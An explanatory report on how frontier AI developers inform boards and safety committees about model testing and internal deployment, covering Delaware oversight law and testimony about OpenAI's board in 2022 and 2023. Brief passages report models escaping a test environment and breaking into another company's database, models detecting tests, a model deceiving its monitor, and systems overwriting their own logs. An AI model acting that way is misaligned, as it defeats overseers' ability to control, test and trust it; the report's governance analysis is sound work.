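# What AI developers tell their boards and safety committees about model testing and early deployment

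## How a model reaches release and who sits above the decision

AI companies test a new model, use it internally and often give a limited group of outside users access before they release it to everyone. Board reporting on model safety is how the people who carry out these steps inform the company's directors, who are responsible for the company as a whole but take little part in its daily work. This reporting matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few developers build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a serious failure could harm people who have never dealt with the developer.

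Many of these developers publish a safety framework, a set of rules for assessing severe risks from their models and deciding what to do about them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025, and notes that most such risk management is still voluntary. A framework typically sets out who tests a model and who decides on its release. Much less is public about how much of the testing is reported to the directors.

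### From training run to general release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A finer division is useful because new exposure begins at more than three points.

A model starts as a large file of numbers, called weights, which a training run adjusts over weeks or months. Engineers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Later they put the model through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the successful attempts. Capable weights can be stolen as soon as they exist. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that this makes training much harder to reverse than release. Withdrawing a public model stops customers from misusing it, but after a training run is halted,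 the weights can still be stolen. A model may also misbehave during training.

Training has therefore become a separate decision. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy and kept its largest planned run on hold, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The following month the company wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. At this stage staff could tell directors what the run is for, what abilities they expect from the model, how well they have protected the weights and what finding would make them stop.

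Next, capability tests measure whether the model could, for instance, help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network. Safeguard tests measure whether the model's refusals, and the filters and monitors around it, withstand attacks. Testing is itself risky, because evaluators often work with "helpful-only" versions that lack the public product's guardrails. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in such a test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into another company's database, an episode Transformer described in *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*.

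A director told that a model "passed" would also need to know which version was tested, how much testing it had, and whether testers ruled out a dangerous capability or only failed to find one. Testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with the later o3, according to Financial Times reporting that The Decoder summarised in *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The same reporting described tests on checkpoints instead of the finished model, which a former technical employee called bad practice. OpenAI maintained that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties on severe risk, treats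 a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also records that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a danger threshold because staff could not rule it out, even without direct evidence that the model had crossed it.

Internal deployment often begins while tests are still running. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if outsiders can use it too. The second definition is more useful to a director, because a model sold to the public may still be writing the training code for its successor.

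Internal deployment increases the risk because the model gains access to real systems. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI staff can connect an internally deployed model to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure. An employee could misuse the model, or the model could pursue goals that nobody gave it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the danger to a new aircraft on a test flight falling on people who were not passengers.

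Charnock and colleagues list what a developer could report about such use, and their list converts easily into questions for a director:

- Which tasks does the model do, and does it work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days?
- What share of the changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review?
- Have staff tried to make the model fool the systems that monitor it?
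- Who has access, which uses does the company forbid, and what will it do if the model behaves badly?

They recommend that developers update benchmark scores at every major internal model update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Their list is meant for regulators and the public, and they recommend summaries and redactions to protect trade secrets. Directors are part of the company and owe it confidentiality, so most of the reasons for summarizing or redacting don't apply to them.

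Outside testing gives the developer a second opinion on its model. The added exposure is modest and comes mainly from more people seeing unreleased models and confidential material. In November 2026 OpenAI named four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff would assess its work from within. Depending on the assessment, they may see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and speak with researchers, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for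 such arrangements and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff. A director needs to know what the assessors asked to see and what the company refused as much as what they concluded. It also matters whom the assessors write for. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish its findings.

In a limited release, a restricted group of outside users works with the model, sometimes without knowing which model it is. They use their own data for their own purposes, a few of which are bad, and try things that no tester thought of. The developer can still cut off access quickly if someone is monitoring use and has the authority to act. Staff could tell directors how many people have access to the model, whether those people know it, what they have found through monitoring, and whether the internal safety review had finished when the release began.

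General release increases the risks of earlier deployment because many more people can use the model. A developer can later withdraw a model if it keeps the weights on its own servers, but not if it publishes them, because copies will survive. Before general release, directors would want the final risk judgment, any dissent from it, and the conditions under which the company would withdraw the model.

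Developers also change models after release. They train them further, connect them to new tools or let customers train them on their own examples (fine-tuning), and any of these changes can undo a safeguard or add a dangerous ability. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI updates its safety report on a model covered by EU law if further training, new integrations or a serious incident materially undermines the basis for accepting the risk. It also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. A director who has seen only the launch assessment may be relying on an outdated description of the model.

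### Who sits above the model

Engineers and evaluators, who know the model first-hand, often report their findings to an internal review panel, a group of staff that assesses a model and advises on or approves its release. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety framework, describes as a group of leaders from across the company. The joint OpenAI and Microsoft Deployment Safety Board is also an internal review panel, despite its name. The chief executive and other senior managers rank above the panels and usually make the release decision.

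The board of directors sits above management. It appoints the chief executive and can remove him or her. Some directors may be executives of the company. Outside directors are neither employees nor executives, and most have other jobs. A board can delegate part of its work to a committee of its members. A board safety committee, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, oversees safety. Committee members may also be part of management. When OpenAI (2024) announced its committee, the chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of the four directors leading it.

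A board observer may attend meetings and receive the papers but cannot vote. When the AI researcher Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he was also to be an observer on the board of its commercial arm, OpenAI Group PBC, as Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. (A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit.) One developer can have several boards, including those of its subsidiaries, and a report to one board does not necessarily reach the others. The directors of the subsidiary OpenAI Ireland Limited, for example, oversee severe risks for the purposes of EU rules, while other boards in the group have their own duties.

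A staff panel differs from a board committee in who can overrule or dismiss whom, though people outside a company easily confuse the two because both have "safety" in the name and review releases. Under OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, the chief executive appointed the SAG's members for one-year terms, according to the news article *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. Such a panel may give blunt advice, and its members will understand the model better than most directors do. But it works for the person it advises and cannot hold that person to account. The board cannot be assumed to know a result just because the panel has seen it.

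Words like "review" and "oversight" can also refer to four different roles. A body may have to approve a release, in which case the release cannot go ahead until that body agrees. It may be consulted, which means it gives its view beforehand but management can still do the opposite. It may only be informed, which means it receives an account, perhaps weeks afterwards, and has no say in the outcome. Or it may have the power to reverse a decision that others have made.

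Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects it, and the board's committee "provides oversight of these decisions". Oversight could mean anything from reading a summary to stopping a launch, and only the detailed rules can specify which.

Directors' power to reverse a decision is less useful than it seems if information reaches them late. They can end a limited release if they learn of it in its first week. But if they learn that weights have been stolen, or that a training run has produced something the company cannot secure, there may be nothing left to reverse. In the early stages, the timing of reports to directors therefore matters about as much as directors' powers to act on them.

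### Where directors get their facts

Outside directors get most of their information about the company from the managers they oversee. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Boards Can Be Better* calls the gap between what management knows and what it presents to the board "information asymmetry." In *Board 3.0*, the law professors Gilson and Gordon (2019) attribute this problem to the standard design of the modern public company board, in which part-time independent directors monitor management with few resources of their own. They argue that such boards rely heavily on the share price as an independent measure of performance. However, a share price carries almost no information about whether a model's safeguards work.

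The information gap between management and the board can persist even if nobody lies. In the theoretical model of *A Theory of Board Control and Size* (2005), insiders and outsiders have different interests, so each side holds back part of what it knows. Boumosleh and Reeb (2009) treat the chief executive as an information gatekeeper and propose that having other managers on the board can reduce that control. They found that chief executives had lower pay and less influence when insiders made up a larger share of the board, although the association weakened as the number of insiders grew. These findings are correlations from before frontier AI existed, but they suggest that it is worth giving the board a second source of information besides the chief executive, and that relying on other executives for it is a limited remedy.

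Christiano, who worked on OpenAI's technical staff from 2017 to 2021, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he hoped to bring "expertise and assistance" to the safety committee. A director with that background can tell a strong test from a weak one, but only if he learns that the test took place.

Speed makes the dependence worse. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring raises a concern about a model's behaviour, and Help Net Security reports that the responsible teams should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a likely serious violation is a false alarm. No part-time board can work at that pace, and directors would be overwhelmed if every alert came to them. A company can instead set escalation rules in advance that state what goes to a higher level, who sends it and how fast.

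Any such rule must specify what information goes to the directors and who sends it, and both may differ between the model's first checkpoint and the latest tool added to it. The information could include every result or only those that cross a threshold, and it could also include the doubts of the people who ran the tests. The sender could be the chief executive whose decision is at stake, the internal review panel, the evaluators, or an outside assessor with direct access to the directors.

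## What company law says directors must be told

Delaware, the legal home of both Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings serious problems to their attention, and to act on the warnings they get. Lawyers call this the oversight duty. Company law has no list of test results that managers must show to directors. The oversight duty is a fiduciary duty, which directors owe because they manage a company on behalf of others. Judges have worked it out case by case, mostly in derivative suits, in which a stockholder sues the directors on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company.

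Nearly all the leading rulings decide motions to dismiss. At that stage the judge assumes that the plaintiff's specific allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach. The well-known accounts of Blue Bell and Boeing are therefore stockholders' allegations, based partly on the companies' own records, that were never proved at trial.

### The duty to have a reporting system

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Chief Justice Strine gives the fullest modern account of the duty and traces it to a 1996 case, *In re Caremark*. Caremark International was a health-care company whose employees had broken federal rules on payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that a board must judge in good faith whether the company's reporting system is designed well enough to bring it the right information in time. He left the level of detail to the directors' business judgment, because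 nobody running a large company can know everything that happens in it. He wrote that directors would be liable only for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight, and he called the claim possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's rule and described two ways directors can break it. They can fail completely to set up a reporting system, or they can set one up and then consciously ignore it. The bank in that case had paid $50 million in fines because employees had not complied with a law against money laundering. Although the bank's system had failed, the court rejected the stockholders' claim against the directors because the board had approved compliance policies, assigned the work to particular departments and received periodic reports from them.

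The court also classed a breach as disloyalty rather than carelessness. *The Ungovernable Machine*, a Stanford Law School post on how the duty applies to self-improving AI, explains that this leaves directors exposed to oversight claims, because a Delaware company can excuse its directors in advance from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty. However, the plaintiff has to show bad faith, which requires proof that the directors knew they were not doing their job, not just that they should have known better.

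Blue Bell Creameries, the company in *Marchand*, made almost nothing but ice cream. In 2015 an outbreak of the bacterium listeria killed three people and led the company to recall every product and lay off more than a third of its workforce. Managers had received warnings for years. Inspectors had reported dripping condensation and poor cleaning since 2009, and the company had five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. An outside laboratory reported positives twice in January 2014, but the minutes of the board meeting on 29 January show no discussion of them.

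The directors did hear good news from the vice president of operations. In April 2014 he mentioned a favourable report from the Texas environmental regulator, and in September he told them that a sanitation audit had gone well. The board met on 19 February 2015, the same day the company took swabs in Texas that tested positive, and again nobody raised listeria. The company issued its first recall four days later.

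Strine listed six failures that the stockholder had adequately alleged:

- No board committee dealt with food safety.
- No regular process or protocol required management to keep the board informed about food safety practices, risks or reports.
- The board had no schedule, such as quarterly or twice a year, for considering the main food safety risks.
- Managers received warnings that, as far as the minutes show, they never passed to the board.
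- Managers gave the board some favourable information but not the important reports that contradicted it.
- The board did not regularly discuss food safety at its meetings.

The directors answered that Blue Bell had sanitation manuals, paid for outside audits and underwent regular government inspections, and that management often spoke to them about operations. The court rejected this argument because the manuals, audits and inspections showed only that managers followed routine rules, and managers at any company discuss operations at board meetings. None of this showed that the board had arranged to hear about safety. Food safety was "essential and mission critical" for a company with one product, and a court could infer bad faith from the board's lack of any effort to learn about it.

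The lower court had dismissed the suit as a complaint about how well Blue Bell's reporting worked, which is not a valid claim. The Supreme Court agreed that such a claim would fail, but thought that Blue Bell had no board-level reporting at all.

In 2021 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for company disputes, applied the same reasoning to Boeing. Two crashes of its 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, had killed 346 people. Boeing was a less extreme case than Blue Bell because it had active committees and a process for managing risk. But according to the complaint, no committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety, the audit committee concentrated on financial risk, and the full board set aside no regular time for safety. No protocol required managers to report on safety, so directors got occasional updates when managers chose to give them, and these were mostly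 favourable or about business strategy. Employees' internal safety complaints had no route to the board.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Red Flags Everywhere!* concludes from the case that general risk oversight and ad hoc updates may not be enough when a risk is mission critical. The court also allowed the claim that the directors had ignored a warning, because they had treated the first crash largely as a publicity problem. The case later settled for $237.5 million, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

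Setting up a committee is not enough if its members do nothing with what they receive. In *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), auditors had spent years warning a vehicle-parts maker's audit committee about irregular transactions, and the court refused to treat the committee's mere existence as a defence. Morrison Foerster describe a recent decision about the credit bureau TransUnion in similar terms.

The closest case to model testing may be *Clovis Oncology* (2019), about a company whose future depended on one cancer drug. Its board had the trial results, but allegedly also saw reports showing that managers were counting unconfirmed responses to the drug in those results, contrary to the trial's protocol, and did nothing.

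### What officers must pass upward

A board depends on others to send it the reports it requires. Vice Chancellor Laster (2023) ruled in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* that corporate officers, the senior managers who run a company from day to day, owe an oversight duty of their own. The Delaware Supreme Court had already held in 2009 that officers owe the same fiduciary duties as directors, and the law firm Morris James describes that decision as paving the way for Laster's ruling.

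The defendant was the head of human resources at McDonald's. Stockholders alleged that he had let a culture of sexual harassment develop, committed harassment himself and not told the directors about the problem. According to the law firm Cadwalader, he argued that only directors owe the duty. The court disagreed and let the case proceed.

Under the ruling, officers must make a good-faith effort to have information systems that bring them relevant facts in time to pass them on. They must also look out for red flags in their own areas, deal with them and report them upward. A red flag is information that is material to an officer's duties or that a more senior officer or the board would want to have. Officers are generally not responsible for problems in other areas, but they cannot ignore credible information that the company is breaking the law just because the matter falls under another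 department.

Officers' duty of oversight fits an AI developer fairly well. If tests show that a model's safeguards fail under attack, the officer in charge of safeguards has information that a board would probably want. The same is true of a security chief who learns that someone may have copied the weights. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Court of Chancery Holds That Corporate Officers Owe Duty of Oversight* (2023) notes that the officers' duty depends more on context than the directors' does. A chief executive is responsible for the whole company, so he has the least room to argue that a problem lay outside his area.

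The ruling, however, covers only officers, and many of the people who know a model best are researchers and evaluators who are not officers. Reporting "upward" may also mean reporting to a more senior manager rather than to the board. An evaluator could properly warn the head of safety, who could properly warn the chief executive. Whether the board heard of the problem would then depend on the chief executive, who has the most to lose from a delayed release. Officers, like directors, are also liable only for bad faith, so an officer who carelessly fails to mention a result is not liable.

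The rule is also contested. Bainbridge (2023), a law professor, responded to the decision in *Delaware Court's McDonald's Opinion*. Bainbridge thinks *Caremark* was a mistake from the outset and sees its extension to officers as another step in its absorbing the rest of corporate law. Three years later, an article from the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2026) still described the extension as debated. Laster dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors in March 2023 because the stockholders had not adequately alleged that the directors responded to the warnings in bad faith, according to JD Supra.

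Officers have a separate duty to be candid when the board is making a decision. In *City of Fort Myers v. Haley* (2020), the chief executive of Towers Watson had negotiated a merger without telling his board about a proposal that could have greatly increased his own pay. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim against him proceed, asking whether the information was relevant and important enough to matter to the directors' decision. Under that test, an executive who asks a board to approve a release and leaves out a bad evaluation could breach this duty without saying anything false.

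Boards of AI developers seldom make the decisions themselves. Where management approves releases and the board only oversees them, as at OpenAI, there may be no board decision for the missing fact to affect. The candour rule then covers less, and directors depend on the vaguer duty to report red flags. Candour was central to the 2023 dispute between OpenAI's board and its chief executive, and the participants have since given conflicting accounts of it.

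### What directors may ask for, delegate and rely on

Section 220(d) of the Delaware General Corporation Law gives every director a right to examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the director's position, so directors need not wait for managers to volunteer information. A company that refuses must prove that the purpose is improper. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the Court of Chancery called a director's right to information "essentially unfettered" and held that it normally extends to the company's legal advice. A company can restrict access by prior agreement or by openly forming a committee without the director. It can also withhold legal advice once the director and the company have plainly become adversaries. None of these exceptions lets a company withhold an evaluation because the chief executive thinks it is too technical or too sensitive for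 the board.

A board observer has no such right and sees only what an agreement provides. Directors have the right, but they must know what to ask for. Blue Bell's directors could have demanded the laboratory reports at any time in 2014. A director who asks an AI developer for "the safety evaluation" may receive the launch summary. To learn about a worrying result from an earlier checkpoint, she would have to ask for the results on every version that staff tested, or already suspect that something had gone wrong.

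Section 141(c) allows a board to give most of its powers to a committee of one or more directors. A board could therefore pass a resolution giving its safety committee authority to stop a release. A staff panel such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot be this kind of committee.

The other directors don't have to repeat the committee's work. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, on reports from its officers, employees and board committees, and on experts whom the company selected with reasonable care. Laster applied this to oversight, saying that directors may rely on an officer who is supervising badly if the board has no reason to know it. Directors may also assume that employees are honest unless they have reason to suspect otherwise.

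Part-time boards could hardly function without this rule, but it leaves a director who receives only reassuring reports in a safer legal position than one who receives a warning and does too little about it. The law punishes directors who refuse to look for problems or do nothing about the ones they find, but it gives other directors no strong reason to check whether management's summaries are complete.

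Delaware amended its corporation statute in March 2025 through SB 21. The changes concern which records stockholders may inspect and deals in which insiders have a personal interest. They did not affect the provisions on committees and reliance, or the oversight duty, which comes from judges' decisions. Directors kept their inspection right under section 220(d). The bill also defined "books and records", and a company might argue that this definition limits what a director may inspect, although *Kalisman* based the director's right on his role as well as the statute's wording.

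### Public benefit corporations and nonprofits

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both public benefit corporations. The ordinary corporation statute governs them except where the special provisions differ, so their directors owe the same oversight duty as Boeing's. But when making decisions, they must weigh profit, the stated public benefit, and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects.

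Section 365 treats directors as having met this duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve it. Nearly any decision will pass the last part of the test, but the requirement to be informed is stricter. A board that approved a risky release without seeing the safety results would struggle to meet it, so the directors of a PBC have a legal reason to ask for those results. The public cannot enforce the balancing duty, because directors owe no duty to outsiders on account of the public benefit. Only stockholders who together own at least 2 percent of the shares, or a smaller stake in a large listed company, can sue to enforce it.

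OpenAI's nonprofit, whose board has the Safety and Security Committee, is a Delaware corporation without stockholders. Much of the same statute applies to it, including the rules on committees and reliance, but its directors owe their loyalty to its charitable purpose. Because it has no investors to bring a derivative suit, the state attorney general is the main enforcer. That could help safety, since an attorney general can act before anyone's shares lose value, but enforcement then depends on the priorities and staffing of a public office that oversees many other charities.

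### Whether model safety is "mission critical"

The argument for applying *Marchand* to AI developers compares their models to Blue Bell's ice cream. Anthropic sells access to its models, and a model that escaped the company's control or helped someone carry out an attack could ruin the business as well as hurt people. Stanford Law School's post calls safety and controllability a "plausible candidate" for mission-critical status at companies whose main product depends on self-improving AI, though it acknowledges that no court has held this. The post adds that a company need not have a single product, because a failure in one self-improving system that underlies ten products would affect all ten. On that view, a diversified company such as Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, could not dismiss model safety as one division's concern.

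The law firm Fenwick's *AI in the Boardroom* (Bafus, Bell and Grasso) likewise advises directors that they have a duty to monitor AI where it is a mission-critical business risk.

If a court agreed, much of what developers publish about safety would carry less weight than one might expect. A safety framework, a staff review panel and a contract with outside testers are evidence that managers work on safety, as Blue Bell's manuals, audits and inspections were. The court would want to know whether a board committee was responsible for safety, how often it met to discuss it, and what managers had to send the committee. It would also compare the evaluators' findings with the board's papers.

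One objection is that Blue Bell and Boeing were both subject to a safety regulator and extensive rules. Delaware courts have been much less willing to hold directors responsible for failing to control business risk where the company broke no law. When Citigroup lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages, the court dismissed the oversight claim against its directors.

The SolarWinds case is a closer parallel to AI. In 2020, attackers corrupted the company's software updates and used them to enter the networks of thousands of customers, including federal agencies. According to the complaint, the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for about two years before the attack was discovered. The court still dismissed the suit because a committee was responsible for cybersecurity, and its poor reporting to the full board did not amount to bad faith. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed. By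 the same logic, a developer that released a dangerous model without breaking any statute might have done no more than make a terrible business judgment.

New statutes have weakened this reply. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report summaries of some risk assessments, and Stanford Law School's post argues that the oversight duty at those companies now has a basis in legal compliance. Directors who knowingly let a company break the law also act in bad faith under a separate theory, one of four that Robert Rhee described in October 2026 on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Columbia Law School's site on corporate law. But a statute helps a plaintiff only where its requirements apply. If no rule requires a developer to report or act on a troubling result, that result remains close to ordinary business risk for the purpose of an oversight claim.

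The Stanford post advises a company's general counsel to present the safety of self-improving AI to the board as a compliance and safety obligation, because directors who treat it as an efficiency project look more like those of SolarWinds. This is good advice for a lawyer who wants the board to take the subject seriously, but one who mainly wants to keep directors out of court could conclude from the same case that it's better to present it as an efficiency project.

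Bad faith is hard to show even where people have died and rules plainly existed. Stockholders sued General Motors' directors over defects that had killed customers, and the court dismissed the claim because the company had a system for reporting risk to the board. The plaintiffs were really complaining that the system should have been better. An AI developer whose safety committee meets every quarter and receives a two-page summary has probably done enough to defeat a claim that it had no reporting system, even if the summary omits most of what the evaluators found. According to the Stanford Law School post, a claim would be strongest if someone had specifically advised the directors that a design choice would make an AI system impossible to monitor, and they had gone ahead without requiring adequate controls.

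Very few of these suits reach trial. Yehonatan Shiman, also on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes an $8 billion case against Meta's directors and officers as perhaps the first oversight claim involving a public company's director to do so. The trial opened in July 2025, and the parties settled the next day. A winning plaintiff would recover only what the company had lost, so harm to outsiders counts only to the extent that the company pays fines or damages or loses customers because of it. The worst outcomes that developers test for would mostly harm people who own no shares in the company.

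Some recent scholarship examines whether directors can trust the information they do get. Matera (2026), in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, considers companies that use AI for compliance monitoring and cybersecurity surveillance, so that software shapes what the board learns. AI developers do this too when they use models to monitor other models. If a model deceived its monitor, officers acting in good faith would have nothing to report. Stanford Law School's post describes a similar problem with systems that rewrite their own code and overwrite the logs, which leaves managers with no history to audit. It suggests that directors require managers to put tamper-proof logs and human approval of sensitive changes in place before deployment, and to report on whether these safeguards work.

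### Written reports as evidence

Company lawyers have reason to be wary of detailed safety papers, because directors are usually safe from liability if they had no reason to suspect a problem, but not if they knew of one and did nothing. A memo reporting a failed safeguard to directors is proof that they knew. If they allow the release and someone gets hurt, a plaintiff can present the memo as the red flag they ignored. A cautious lawyer may therefore prefer a spoken briefing, or a summary that omits the worst result.

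The 2025 amendments to section 220 arguably gave companies more reason to keep bad test results out of board papers. Stockholders often use the section to obtain company records before they sue. They are now mostly limited to formal documents, such as board minutes and the materials directors received for their decisions. To get much else, including staff emails, they generally have to show a compelling need, unless the company failed to keep the formal records. A bad evaluation is therefore now easier for stockholders to obtain if it is in the board's papers than if it is only in a researcher's email.

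The stockholder who sued Blue Bell's directors obtained the board's minutes and found almost nothing about food safety in them, and the court inferred that the board had not discussed it. After the Boeing ruling, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) stressed the importance of documenting safety oversight in a form that the company can give to stockholders who ask for it. A plaintiff may still find a result that was left out of the board's papers, because a suit that survives a motion to dismiss usually gives the plaintiff access to emails.

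In *City of Birmingham v. Good* (2017), which Strine cites, written bad news helped the directors. The board of an energy company had received presentations that identified problems with its coal-ash ponds and described what managers were doing about regulators' concerns. The court relied on those presentations in dismissing the claim. A safety paper would give an AI developer's directors similar protection if it set out the unfavourable result and management's proposed response, and if the minutes recorded what the directors decided and when they would check that it had been done.

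## Testimony about OpenAI's board in 2022 and 2023

The fullest public evidence of what an AI developer's directors learned about particular models concerns OpenAI in 2022 and 2023. At the time, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the whole organisation, including the commercial arm that sold the models. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who sat on the board from November 2018 to November 2023, testified that she had been cautiously optimistic about this structure because it could resist pressure from investors. The Mendocino Voice (2026), reporting her testimony, wrote that the structure needed OpenAI's leaders to keep the board informed.

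Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk filed in 2024 against OpenAI, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Microsoft. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and later started a competitor, xAI. He claimed that the defendants had turned a charity into a business that enriched its insiders. At the trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, the jury watched recorded depositions, in which lawyers had questioned witnesses under oath before the trial. Lying in a deposition is perjury, so this testimony deserves more weight than an interview. However, the jury saw only selected segments, and Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman had misled his board.

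The other main source is a 16,000-word investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in The New Yorker, which Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discussed for the legal site Lawfare. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), the reporters conducted more than 100 interviews and used internal documents, including memos by two former OpenAI leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei. The article describes the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). The memos show that insiders were complaining long before Musk sued, but don't prove the complaints were fair.

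No court decided what OpenAI's directors had heard about ChatGPT or GPT-4 Turbo. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the jury took two hours on 18 May to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims. On the verdict form, which appears in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals 134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), the jury answered only the questions about the time limit. The cut-off dates for the three claims ran from August 2021 to August 2022, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), and the jury found that any harm to Musk had come before them. Both products came out after the last of those dates, so the jury could reach its verdict without deciding what the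 directors had heard about them.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In July 2026, International Business Times Australia still described this as a vow. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports an appeal that xAI filed the same month in a separate case.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Three of the four episodes below involve the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a staff panel that OpenAI and Microsoft set up to review AI systems before release. Press accounts also call it the "joint safety board", the "joint safety committee" and the "internal safety board". None of these names refers to OpenAI's board of directors.

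The panel covered both OpenAI and Microsoft because both could release OpenAI's models. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019 and used its models in products such as the Bing search engine, so a panel with authority over only OpenAI's staff could not have stopped a launch by Microsoft. The panel reviewed new models and new features. It became an issue with GPT-4 Turbo whether the panel also had to review a revised version of a model it had already reviewed.

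Reports of the trial do not name the panel's members, which makes the testimony harder to judge. An executive on the panel would have known its decisions first-hand, but any other executive might have repeated a colleague's mistake.

The panel's approval also did not prove that a model was safe. Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University and an OpenAI director from 2021 to 2023, testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge. Toner said the panel's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

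OpenAI's directors had authority over the OpenAI staff who took part in the panel's reviews, but not over the Microsoft staff. None of the accounts describes a rule requiring the panel to report its decisions to the directors. Directors heard about those decisions from Altman or in informal conversation, and once a director asked for the paperwork.

### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

In 2022, before GPT-4's public release in March 2023, Microsoft tested an early version of the model on Bing users in India who did not know which model was answering them. Madhyamam, summarising The New Yorker, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the Deployment Safety Board (DSB).

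It is hard to establish what OpenAI's managers knew about Microsoft's test. If OpenAI advised against the test, someone there knew about the plan, but Madhyamam also reports that nobody told OpenAI's leadership at the time. Both could be true if less senior staff gave the advice, or if the leaders knew of the proposal but not that Microsoft had gone ahead.

McCauley learned of the test informally, after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, also says that Altman failed to tell the board. Either he already knew about the test and left out something that any outside director would have wanted to hear, or staff who should have told him had not done so. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told The New Yorker that the incident was "kind of completely ignored",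 which suggests that staff knew about it by then.

Altman could have told the directors about the test at the meeting once he knew. The OpenAI staff who had advised against the test could have told the board that Microsoft had ignored them, although no known procedure gave staff a way to do so. Microsoft could also have told the board, but it had no seat on it and little reason to report its own breach.

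Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. The evidence that Microsoft had no clearance, and that OpenAI's directors were not told, comes mainly from press reports based on interviews and internal documents.

At the trial, Microsoft presented itself as absent from most of the story. Lopatto noted that its lawyers asked witness after witness whether Microsoft had been there. But Microsoft carried out the test in India. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told Axios in February 2023, "You have to get it out and test it with ..." He was not discussing India, but his remark shows how the company thought about public trials around the time of the Indian test. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the NYU Stern Center for Business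 and Human Rights, quotes the remark. The Center had recommended more laboratory testing first.

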